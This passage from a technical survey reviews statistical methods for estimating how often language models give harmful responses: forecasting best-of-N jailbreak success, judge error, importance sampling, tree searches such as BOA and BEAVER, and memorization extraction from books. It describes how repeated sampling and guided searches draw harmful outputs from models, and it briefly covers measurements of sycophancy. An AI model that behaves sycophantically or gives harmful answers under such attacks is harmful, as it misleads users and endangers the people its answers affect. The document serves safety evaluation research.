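Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead estimate how success probabilities vary across the whole set of prompts. They assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution and choose its parameters, α and β, to fit the number of successes on each prompt. The parameter α describes how the probabilities are distributed near zero, which determines how quickly the remaining prompts break. If R(n) is the observed share of prompts broken after n tries, the forecast for N tries is

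R(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n / N)^α

For example, if 100 tries break 70% of prompts and α is 0.4, increasing to 1,000 tries divides the unbroken 30% by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. That leaves about 12% unbroken, so the forecast is that 1,000 tries break 88% of prompts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar approach for capability tests, averaging 1 − (1 − p)^k over a fitted distribution of success rates p.

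Feng and colleagues tested their forecast on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 tries per request, it predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The largest error was about six points, and most forecasts were slightly too low. They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack was less successful than another with a single try but more successful with 15.

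The formula assumes that every prompt will eventually break, because a Beta distribution gives no group of prompts exactly zero probability of breaking. Top-k and top-p sampling can create such a group. In all twelve combinations that Feng and colleagues tested, at least 72% of requests broke within 1,000 tries. The results are therefore weak evidence that the method works for a model that resists most requests however often an attacker tries.

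### Judge errors set a floor

More samples cannot correct a judge's mistakes. Let h be the true harm probability, t the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

t × h + f × (1 − h)

Even if the model never produces a harmful response, the measured rate is f.

Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge catches every harmful response but also flags one harmless response in 1,000. In a million responses, the judge flags about 100 harmful ones and 1,000 harmless ones, so about 91% of the flagged responses are false alarms. The measured rate is 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. More samples would make that measurement more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

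The judge's false alarms also add up over many responses to the same request. Beyer and colleagues warn that this makes many-try attacks look more successful than they are. A forecast of success at 1,000 tries has the same weakness because it predicts what the judge will flag.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for h:

h = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

But a small error in f can greatly change the estimate of h. If the evaluator in the example believed f was 0.0009 instead of 0.001, the estimate would double. Showing that f is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless responses with no false alarm.

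Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check flagged responses wherever possible. In the example, that means reading about 1,100 of the million responses. Checking removes most false alarms if the readers are reliable, but it doesn't recover harmful responses that the judge missed.

A judge's errors can also make one model look safer than another when both are equally harmful. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each respond harmfully half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge catches more of one model's harmful responses and wrongly flags more of its harmless ones, so it measures a harmful response rate of 60% for that model and 46% for the other.

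Something similar happened in the comparison of o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 313 harmful requests, an automated judge rated 274 of o1's responses safe and 247 of Claude's. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Human reviewers rated 92% of o1's responses safe and 90% of Claude's, a gap that would occur by chance about 38% of the time. The automated judge had understated Claude's safety by about 11 percentage points and o1's by about 4.5. Testing more prompts would have reduced the statistical uncertainty but would not have corrected the judge's errors.

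Judges often disagree. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on about 5.3 million responses from ten attacks on 25 models. The judges' attack success rates differed by up to 25 percentage points for individual attacks and up to 24 for individual models.

### When more sampling changes the comparison

Two of the models that Broadwater tested show how far a comparison can shift. In the shallow test described earlier, which used 90 prompts, GPT-OSS 20B scored 0.989 out of 1 for safety and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. With 100 responses per prompt at the same temperature, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. The size of the difference depends on what counts as a failure:

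| Responses counted as failures | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Harmful, or no clear refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| Harmful, no clear refusal, or incoherent | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

Repeated sampling cannot explain all of the contrast, though Broadwater attributes it to that. More responses make an average more precise without changing its expected value. The small test gave half credit to responses without a clear refusal and none to harmful or incoherent ones. Applying that scoring to the larger test's results gives Gemma about 0.88, which is too far below 0.978 for chance to plausibly explain the gap. Something else probably differed between the tests, such as how the judge applied its labels.

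*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the number of responses can change a comparison between models. With one response per request, one attack succeeded on 20% of 100 harmful requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses per request, it succeeded on 87% and 79%. With only 100 requests, the eight-point gap at 50 responses could be due to chance, but the much steeper rise for Gemma probably is not. The requests to Gemma also differed in difficulty, because if the attack had a 20% chance of success on each of them, it would have succeeded on practically all of them within 50 responses.

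Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5 7B four sets of requests. In every set, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose as they sampled more responses per request. Most of the extra responses were near-identical refusals, so they developed a method that favours responses with different meanings. Across several models, it matched the success rate of large-scale random sampling with 8% to 29% of the computation. The method is useful for finding failures, but it does not draw responses at the model's own probabilities, so an evaluator can't use the share of harmful responses it finds to estimate the probability of harm.

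## Estimating rare outputs without brute-force sampling

An evaluator can use a search that makes harmful responses more common and still estimate their original probability by correcting for the change. Several methods do this, and in good conditions they need far fewer responses than *brute-force sampling*, in which the evaluator draws many responses from the model itself and counts the harmful ones. When these methods fail, they tend to underestimate the probability, often with no sign of a problem.

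### Rare single tokens

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simplified version of the problem. They estimated how often a model's most probable next token was a particular rare token when the input was generated at random under a formal rule. One rule produced strings of hexadecimal characters, and another random English words. They used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the inputs. Most of the later methods instead fix the prompt and estimate the probability of a rare response.

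Their models had only one, two or four layers, so they could run each one on about 4.3 billion random inputs and measure the true probabilities. For each model and rule, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once with brute-force sampling.

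They compared two families of methods. The first, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the rare token is more common, and reweights the results. One version adjusts the probability of each input token separately. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

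*Activation extrapolation* estimates the probability of a rare token without searching for inputs that produce it. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the rare token would be the model's most likely output. The more successful version splits each recorded activation into two parts, assumes that the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recorded activations can yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

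Both versions of importance sampling beat both versions of activation extrapolation. The version that treats tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random-walk version on the larger ones. But before scoring each method's estimates, Wu and Hilton rescaled them with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. An evaluator of a real model would not have those probabilities.

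Wu and Hilton still see a need for methods that do not search for examples. They imagine a model that applies a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input into a fixed-length number. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, so importance sampling fails. But we can easily estimate the probability of any particular hash by treating the function's output as random.

### How importance sampling works

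Let P(y) be the probability that the target model gives response y to a prompt, and let Q(y) be the probability that a second model gives it. Multiplying and dividing by Q(y) leaves the harm probability unchanged:

sum over y of P(y) × judge(y) = sum over y of Q(y) × [P(y) / Q(y)] × judge(y)

The right-hand side is an average over responses from the second model. An evaluator can therefore draw n responses from the second model, give each one the *weight* w(y) = P(y) / Q(y), and calculate

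estimate = (1/n) × sum of w(y) × judge(y) over the n responses

This estimate is unbiased if the second model can produce every harmful response that the target can.

Suppose the target responds harmfully with probability 0.0001 and the second model with probability 0.5. Suppose the second model is 5,000 times as likely as the target to give each harmful response, so each has a weight of 0.0002. Out of 500 responses from the second model, about 250 will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001. The number of harmful responses has a standard deviation of about 11, so the estimate's relative standard error is about 4.5%.

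With brute-force sampling, 500 responses from the target would include no harmful ones 95% of the time, so the estimate would be zero. Otherwise it would be at least 0.002, 20 times too high. The relative error is about 450%, and reducing it to 4.5% would take about 5 million responses.

This is an ideal case because all the harmful responses have equal weights. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the effect of unequal weights from the effect of seeing few harmful responses. If r is the share of the second model's responses that are harmful, the squared relative error is

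[(1 − r) / r + D / r] / n

D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how far the second model distorts the relative probabilities of the harmful responses. In the ideal case, r is 0.5 and D is zero, so the squared relative error is 1/500 and the relative error is 4.5%.

D tends to grow with the length of the response, because a response's weight is the product of a ratio for each token:

w(y) = [P(y₁) / Q(y₁)] × [P(y₂ | y₁) / Q(y₂ | y₁)] × …

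Small differences at each token multiply into large differences between whole responses. For example, assume that each token's ratio varies independently by about 10% (a standard deviation of 0.1 in its logarithm) and that half of the second model's responses are still harmful:

| Harmful responses | D | Relative error with 500 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 4.5% |
| 100 tokens long | 1.7 | 9% |
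| 400 tokens long | 54 | 47% |
| 900 tokens long | 8,100 | 570% |

At 900 tokens, importance sampling is less accurate than brute force, even though harmful responses are 5,000 times as common in the second model.

### Sampling from a less safe variant

Angell and colleagues use a copy of the target as their second model and adjust its internal activations to make harmful responses more common. A stronger adjustment produces harmful responses more often, but the responses resemble the target's less, so their weights vary more.

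Two further settings keep the copy close to the target. One mixes the target's next-token probabilities into the copy's. If the target makes up 20% of the mixture, no token's ratio can exceed 5. The other samples only the first few tokens of a response from the copy and the rest from the target. The later tokens' ratios are then exactly 1, so the weight doesn't become more variable as the response gets longer. This second setting should work best when the opening largely determines whether the response is harmful.

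The perfect second model would give only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the target. Nobody can build it directly, so Angell and colleagues use the *cross-entropy method* to find the settings that come closest. They generate responses under randomly chosen settings, keep the harmful ones and weight them to reflect their probability under the target. For each candidate setting s, they then compute

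sum of w(y) × judge(y) × log Q_s(y)

and choose the setting with the highest total. This favours a copy that often gives the harmful responses that the target is most likely to give. They choose one setting for each target model, using a tenth of the requests, and apply it to all of them.

The method gave estimates similar to those from the 10,000-sample experiment described earlier, with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. It could estimate harm probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 responses. This reduction is far smaller than the 10,000-fold reduction in the ideal case, probably in large part because real weights are unequal.

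Angell and colleagues also tested *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) and *hallucination* (inventing facts), which can both occur on harmless prompts. They used 20 leading questions for each behaviour and two target models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as brute force at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

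The brute-force results are a poor standard for the rarest responses. One harmful response in 10,000 samples gives a 95% interval for the true probability of about 0.0000025 to 0.00056, a factor of more than 200. Angell and colleagues also left requests out of the comparison if brute force found no harmful response, which excluded 26% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B.

The exclusion could make the method look better or worse than it is. If importance sampling estimated a harm probability of 0.01 for an excluded request, the comparison would miss a clear mistake, because 10,000 draws at that probability would almost certainly have included a harmful response. A request with a true harm probability of 0.00001 enters the comparison only if brute-force sampling happens to produce a harmful response, which makes the brute-force estimate at least ten times the true value. A correct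 importance-sampling estimate would then look too low.

Ordinary sampling of responses to the rewrites with the highest estimates provides a separate check on those estimates, but not on the low ones. With 100 responses sampled per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 61% of these rewrites, compared with 11% of the original requests.

### Training the second model

Angell and colleagues need examples of the behaviour they are measuring in order to build and tune their second model. Yang and colleagues point out that such examples may be unavailable when the behaviour is extremely rare. They instead train a copy of the target model to increase a score that tends to rise with the behaviour, such as the probability of one step that the behaviour requires. A penalty limits how far the copy's next-token probabilities move from the target's, and a program strengthens the penalty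 when the weights become too uneven.

They tested this on events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately, such as whether a particular token appears anywhere in a response. An ordinary response is useful for that calculation even if the token never appears in it, because the evaluator can add up the probability the model gave the token at each step. This let them check estimates of probabilities as low as one in a billion, far below the range of the harmfulness tests.

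The tests on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, covered events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. For 50-token responses, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while brute force needed about 92 million. Including the compute used to train the second model, the method required about 950 times less compute than brute force.

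Training wastes compute when events are more common. For one event with a probability of 0.0026, the method used about 59 times as much compute as brute force. The method also saved less compute when an event could happen in more ways. When three particular tokens had to appear in any order, the largest reduction in compute was 11-fold, including training.

Training in these tests could also use an unusually good score, the probability of a token. Yang and colleagues could directly increase it at every step to make the token appear more often. No equally simple score exists for dangerous medical advice, for example. In their preliminary experiments, estimates became less accurate as the score tracked the event less closely.

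### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe variant, but they avoid weights altogether. They blend the two models by averaging their logits at each token:

blended logits = α × (target's logits) + (1 − α) × (variant's logits)

The blended model is the variant at α = 0 and the target at α = 1. They measure how often it complies with each harmful request at several values of α. They found that once compliance falls below 50%, its logarithm declines in roughly a straight line as α increases. They fit a line to those points and extend it to α = 1.

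If a blend complies 30% of the time at α = 0.5 and 3% at α = 0.7, for example, its compliance falls tenfold for each 0.2 increase in α. Extending this trend to the target gives a compliance rate of about 0.1%. The evaluator can measure the first two rates with 100 responses each.

Extending the line magnifies small errors. If the evaluator had seen one compliant response at α = 0.7 instead of three, the estimate for the target would have been about 0.00006, or 16 times lower. Pernice and Aranguri reduce this problem by fitting more points, but they acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

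They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. They checked which of these requests the model complied with at least once in 100,000 responses. Their method separated those requests from the ones it never complied with as well as brute-force sampling did with up to 30 times as many responses.

AUROC, the score used here, is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen request that drew compliance above a randomly chosen one that did not. It depends only on the order of the estimates, so it would be the same if every estimate were 1,000 times too high. The 30-fold saving is therefore good evidence that the method can identify the requests most likely to fail, but not that its probabilities are accurate.

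Pernice and Aranguri also report that their method beat importance sampling. Their version of importance sampling drew responses directly from the less safe variant, without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to even out the weights, so the comparison does not show which of the two published methods is better.

### Markov chains

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, presented at ICML, use *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a method that generates each sample by altering the previous one. A program starts with a response, cuts it at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new response under a rule that favours higher values of some score s(y). After enough steps, the responses follow a tilted version of the output distribution:

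P_λ(y) = P(y) × e^(λ × s(y)) / Z

A larger λ shifts more probability toward high-scoring outputs, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight that converts back to the original distribution is Z × e^(−λ × s(y)). P(y) cancels out, so the evaluator never needs the model's probabilities. The program runs chains with several values of λ and combines their results to estimate Z and the original distribution.

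Dorman and colleagues tested this on an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They estimated how often its stories would be very hard to read, unusually probable, or unusually improbable. With about the same number of generated tokens as brute-force sampling, the chains reached events that were orders of magnitude rarer. Some estimates for the rarest events changed by almost 100% when the chains ran twice as long, so they are probably right only to within an order of magnitude.

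The method needs a score that changes gradually, as readability does. If a judge returns only 0 or 1, the score stays the same as a harmless response gets closer to a harmful one. A chain can also get stuck among similar responses because it changes a response piece by piece. When Yang and colleagues ran this method on their own test events, they found no instances of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

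Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to prompts in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They generate 1,000 random strings of tokens, send them to a model and keep the 10% that produce the longest responses. They then make small random changes to those prompts, accepting only changes that keep the response above the length cut-off, and repeat the process with a higher cut-off.

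For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a response that long was therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.0003. The estimate took 3,700 prompts, and brute-force sampling with the same number would have produced about one such response.

The result applies to random strings that few users would send, and it concerns length rather than harm. Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates against brute force in only four cases and do not claim accuracy for much rarer events. But the method works on a commercial model whose internals the evaluator can't see.

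### Why an estimate can be far too low

Importance sampling can give an estimate that looks precise but leaves out most of the harm. Suppose the target model responds harmfully with probability 0.0001, split equally between responses that comply openly and responses that begin with a refusal but then help anyway. A less safe variant that rarely refuses might comply openly with probability 0.499 and give the mixed response with probability only 0.001.

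In 500 responses from the variant, the mixed kind would be absent 61% of the time. The estimate would then be about 0.00005, half the true value, while the error estimated from the weights would be only 4.5%. Otherwise, a single mixed response would raise the estimate to about 0.00015. The estimates are correct on average, but most evaluators would get one that is too low. If the missing kind made up 99% of the target's harmful responses, the estimate would be too low by a factor of 100.

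Yang and colleagues warn that the second model may fail to cover unobserved responses even if the observed ones have similar weights. Angell and colleagues' tuning has the same weakness because it uses only harmful responses that one of the candidate copies has produced.

This makes very small estimates hard to interpret. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's harm probability at 0.000000000005. Phi-4 may almost never respond harmfully to that request, or the second model may have produced harmful responses that Phi-4 would almost never give and missed the likelier ones. Sampling directly from Phi-4 gives an upper limit that does not depend on the second model, but 10,000 harmless responses only put the harm probability below about 0.0003, with 95% confidence.

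Judge errors can instead make an estimate too high. In the ideal case above, the target almost always gives harmless responses and the second model gives them half the time, so a typical harmless response has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one such response in a sample of 500, it adds 0.004 to the estimate, 40 times the true harm probability. An evaluator should therefore read any flagged response that has a large weight.

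### Access and untested settings

Angell and colleagues modify the target's activations, so they need its weights. Pernice and Aranguri need a less safe variant of the target and the logits of both models. A developer has all of these for its own models, but an outside evaluator usually has them only for models that anyone can download. Dorman and colleagues need only the target's responses, but the interface must let them restart generation partway through a response.

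The tests on harmful requests used small open-weight models, single requests and no reasoning before the answer. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their method to reasoning models. The judge can read only the final answer, but the weight has to include every token of the reasoning as well:

w = P(reasoning, answer) / Q(reasoning, answer)

Reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, so the weights could vary enormously unless the second model writes only a small part of it. One proposal for conversations is to use a simulated user and multiply the weights across turns. The simulated user's probabilities cancel, but the model's ratios accumulate with every turn. AI agents that work for hours would produce even longer sequences. Yang and colleagues intend their method for such agents but have tested it only on responses of at most 50 tokens.

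## What exact probabilities cost to compute

Importance sampling can underestimate a harm probability with no visible sign. An evaluator who can see a model's next-token probabilities can avoid this by computing the probability exactly. For one fixed string, this takes a single pass through the model. For a set of strings, such as all harmful answers to a request, the evaluator has to add up the probabilities of every string in the set, and there are usually far too many to list.

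### One known text

When a model reads a prompt and a finished response together, it computes the next-token probabilities at every position in one pass. The evaluator multiplies the probabilities of the response's tokens to get the probability of the whole response. Generating a 50-token response takes 50 sequential passes and produces only one sample.

This suits audits of *memorization*, which test how much of its training data a model can reproduce, because the auditor already has the text. The usual audit gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the rest word for word. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no test with the probability of the exact continuation. In one example, greedy decoding reproduced 36 tokens of a 50-token continuation,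 then chose a wrong token because the correct one was only the second most probable. With top-k sampling at k = 40, the same model produces the whole continuation 16.2% of the time.

At that rate, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one copy. The same formula gives the chance of seeing at least one harmful response. To check the formula, Hayes and colleagues sampled 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results matched.

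*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 200 books and 14 models. It took 100-token passages starting about every ten characters, used the first half of each as the prompt and computed the probability of the second half. *The Great Gatsby* alone gives about 27,000 passages. The whole project took the equivalent of 394 days on a single graphics processor. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within about 10% by sampling takes around 100,000 responses, so sampling at that rate for every passage of *The Great Gatsby* would have taken about 2.7 billion responses from each model.

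For Llama 3.1 70B, the table shows how much of two books lies in continuations that the model reproduces with at least a given probability:

| Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The same model had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contains both books. A low average can hide a few extreme cases, as it can with harm probabilities.

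### Near-copies

The exact probability that a model produces a near-copy of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the near-copies, such as versions with one changed comma. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token text has more than 10^12 versions that differ from it in at most two tokens. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, avoid listing them all. At each step, their program extends the 20 most probable partial continuations by one token and keeps the 20 most probable results. It then adds up the exact probabilities of the near-copies it has found. The total is a lower bound on the probability of a near-copy, and finding it takes about as much computation as sampling 20 responses.

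Greedy decoding exactly reproduced 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The share rose to 1.42% when counting every passage the model had at least a 0.001 probability of reproducing exactly, and to 2.57% when including near-copies with up to five edits.

The search works because memorized text consists mostly of the tokens the model rates most probable. Any token other than the most probable one has a probability of at most 0.5, and 0.5^10 is slightly below 0.001. A 50-token continuation with a probability of 0.001 can therefore contain at most nine such tokens, so a search that stays close to the most probable tokens will probably find it. Harmful answers need not follow this pattern, because a model can express the same harmful advice in a great many ways, each very improbable.

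### How large the sum is

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10^102 possible strings of 20 tokens, which is roughly the length of a sentence. Top-k sampling with k = 10 reduces this to 10^20, but a computer checking a billion strings per second would still need about 3,000 years to check them all.

Computing the exact probability of even a single answer requires two further sums. The first is over *tokenizations*, the different ways of splitting a text into tokens. A model might produce the word "unsafe" as one token or as "un" followed by "safe", and a reader would see no difference. A ten-letter word has 512 possible splits if every fragment is in the vocabulary. The one-pass calculation covers only one split, normally the standard one, so it gives a lower bound on the probability of the text. The bound is usually close because models learn mostly from the standard split. Sampling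 doesn't require this sum, because the model can produce any of the splits when it generates a response.

The other is the sum over lines of hidden reasoning, described earlier, for models that reason before they answer. With k = 10, there are 10^1000 possible lines of 1,000 tokens. Evaluators can instead sample the reasoning and calculate exact probabilities only for the answer that follows, but the result then depends partly on chance.

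### A lower bound from part of the tree

The harm probability is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful responses, and the tree search by Nazeri and colleagues computes only part of that sum. Since no probability is negative, the partial sum can't exceed the full one. Any set of harmful responses therefore gives a lower bound on the harm probability, however the evaluator found them.

This lets Nazeri and colleagues guide the search with a rule of thumb. They average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful example responses and over 64 harmless ones, and use the difference between the two averages as a "harmful direction". The program scores each partial response by its probability and by how closely its activations match that direction, then extends the one with the highest score. If the direction is a poor guide, the search wastes computation and the bound is low but still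 correct.

When the judge flags a partial response, the program stops there and counts its whole probability, including every possible continuation. This is valid only if nothing the model adds later could remove the flag. A list of forbidden terms meets this condition because a forbidden term stays in the text. A misinformation judge may not meet it, because it might flag a false claim and then withdraw the flag when the next sentence explains the error. If a flagged opening has a probability of 0.01 and continuations with such a correction account for half of that, the program adds 0.01 to the lower bound when it should add 0.005. The bound could then be higher than the true harm probability.

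In four experiments with small open-weight models, ordinary sampling never found a harmful response. The search gave bounds from about 4 × 10^-34 to 1.3 × 10^-6, apart from two settings in which it also found nothing. These are the results for a weapons-related question to Phi-4, with k = 10:

| Temperature | Lower bound on harm probability |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 4 × 10^-34 |
| 0.6 | 8 × 10^-23 |
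| 0.8 | 1 × 10^-17 |
| 1.0 | 2 × 10^-14 |

The comparison with sampling is weaker than it looks. Both methods had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, and sampling's 95% upper limit of 26.4% corresponds to only 12 responses. If 5% of responses were harmful, a sample of 12 would include no harmful ones more than half the time. At temperature 1, the two methods together show only that the harm probability probably lies between 2 × 10^-14 and 0.26, a range of 13 orders of magnitude.

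### What a bound of 10^-14 is worth

If the harm probability were 2 × 10^-14, a service that received this question a million times a day would give a harmful answer about once in 120,000 years, and nobody would delay a release over that risk. But the true probability could be far higher, so the bound is not reassuring.

Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful responses they found that the model "cannot be certified for safety". No model that samples from its full vocabulary could meet that standard, because the softmax function gives every token a probability above zero. Every forbidden term therefore has some chance of appearing, and no search is needed to prove it. The result with k = 10 is slightly more informative, because it shows that the model can produce a forbidden term using only its ten most probable tokens at each step.

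A better way to interpret tiny probabilities, used in research on memorization, is to compare them with the probabilities of text the model cannot have seen. As a control, the 2025 book study tested Llama 3.1 on books published after its training. For one novel, only one of about 62,000 passages reached a probability of about 10^-16, which Cooper and colleagues compare to the chance of a monkey typing it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turns such controls into a formal test, which counts a training passage as memorized only if its probability is higher than a baseline measured on comparable unseen text. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for 50-token passages from books were between 10^-27 and 10^-21.

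A probability of 10^-20 can therefore be good evidence that a model has learned a text, even though nobody will ever sample it. Cooper and colleagues distinguish learning from extractability by calling a passage extractable only if it passes the test and a user could almost certainly obtain it within a realistic number of queries. Nazeri and colleagues have no comparable baseline for harmful answers, so a bound of 10^-14 might reflect a suppressed tendency to help with weapons, or the model might give similar probabilities to many other odd phrases.

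### The jailbreak oracle

In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) ask whether any single harmful response has a probability above some threshold, given a model, a prompt, decoding settings and a judge. This yes-or-no question, which they call the *jailbreak oracle problem*, replaces the sum. Their search program, BOA, appeared at the MLSys conference in 2026.

A fixed threshold would exclude nearly all long responses, because probability falls with every added token. Lin and colleagues therefore make the threshold depend on the length n:

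threshold(n) = ε × (average probability of the first n tokens of a sampled response)

With ε = 10^-4, a harmful response counts if it is at least a ten-thousandth as probable as a typical response of the same length. They describe this as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations, but that would be true only if a typical response had a probability close to 1. If a typical response had a probability of 10^-10, the threshold would be 10^-14.

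BOA first samples ten ordinary responses. If none is harmful, it searches the tree, using a language model to score how promising each partial response is. In the first 20 tokens it tries eligible tokens with equal probability, because safety training mostly affects how a response begins. Lin and colleagues gave it ten minutes for each of 128 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests for which it found a harmful response, compared with ordinary sampling that processed the same number of tokens, for five of the eight models:

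| Model | Sampling | BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |

Decoding settings mattered more than the search method. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 24% under the default top-p setting to more than 90% under top-k with k at 5, 10 or 20. When the model is nearly certain of a refusal, top-p may keep only the refusal token, while top-k always keeps other tokens too.

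A positive answer includes the harmful response, so anyone with the model can recompute the response's probability in one pass and read the response to check the judge. Checking the judge matters because BOA's tree search evaluated about 9,700 sequences per request, which gives a judge many chances to make a mistake, and the search favours whatever the judge scores highly.

A negative result from BOA is much weaker evidence than a positive one. For Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found a harmful response to 31 requests, ran out of time on 89, and finished the search without finding one for only eight. Even a complete search would not show that harm is rare, because BOA tests each response's probability against the threshold separately. Half of a model's responses could be harmful without any single wording reaching the threshold. Lin and colleagues describe BOA as a tool for finding failures, not for verifying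 safety.

### Bounds from both sides

To prove that harm is rare, an evaluator has to account for the responses that the search has not examined. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, do this by dividing the tree's total probability of 1 into three parts: complete responses that the judge passes, complete responses that it flags, and everything unresolved. The unresolved part could turn out entirely harmless or entirely harmful, so

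flagged ≤ harm probability ≤ flagged + unresolved

In BEAVER's worked example, a toy model answers a question about listing files with a computer command, and the judge forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. After eight passes, the program has cleared responses with a total probability of 0.58 and flagged responses with a total of 0.09. The remaining 0.33 is unresolved, so the harm probability is between 0.09 and 0.42. If the program may flag a forbidden command as soon as it appears, the lower bound rises to 0.17 after only five passes. BEAVER therefore needs fewer passes when harm is persistent, but it also works when harm is not.

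BEAVER always extends the most probable unresolved sequence, until none has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε. At any length, fewer than 1/ε sequences can be above ε, because their probabilities add up to at most 1. For responses of up to 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, the search therefore needs at most 32,000 passes, whatever the size of the vocabulary. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that a search extending one sequence per pass cannot reach the same tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER. But the sequences left over can have a large total probability even though each one is improbable.

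The judge can be any program that always gives the same label to the same complete response, such as a word search, a code analyser, a trained classifier or a language model run deterministically. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models for leaked email addresses, toxic text and insecure code, with 300 adversarial prompts for each task. They limited responses to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks.

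The bounds were tight when the model had few plausible answers. For email addresses, Qwen3-4B's average harm probability was between 48.3% and 48.7%, after about 16 passes per prompt. For toxic text it was between 9% and 32%, after about 560. Reducing the tolerance narrows the gap slowly, as these results for the same model on insecure code show:

| Tolerance ε | Passes per prompt | Average gap between bounds |
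|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 39 points |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 25 points |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 15 points |

Each tenfold reduction in ε requires about five times as many passes and removes a little over a third of the gap. Proving that harm occurs less than once in 10,000 responses would require reducing the average gap to 0.01 points, which would take hundreds of trillions of passes per prompt if that pattern continued. Sampling about 30,000 responses of 32 tokens would take about a million passes and, if all of them were harmless, would support the same claim with 95% confidence.

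Wadhwa and colleagues also ran their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' search, giving it the same budget that BEAVER had used on each prompt. On 50 toxicity prompts to Gemma 3 12B, this search proved that the probability of harm was above 10% for 20 prompts, compared with 47 for BEAVER. The result is little evidence of how the methods compare when harm is rare, because a search that starts with the most probable responses has an advantage when many of them are harmful.

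For reasoning models, they sampled 50 lines of reasoning per prompt and bounded the probability that the answer following each one was harmful. With a version of DeepSeek-R1, seven of ten toxicity prompts were provably risky after some lines of reasoning and provably safe after others. The bounds on each answer are proven, but any claim about the whole prompt still depends on which lines of reasoning the evaluator sampled.

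### Whether assurance requires proof

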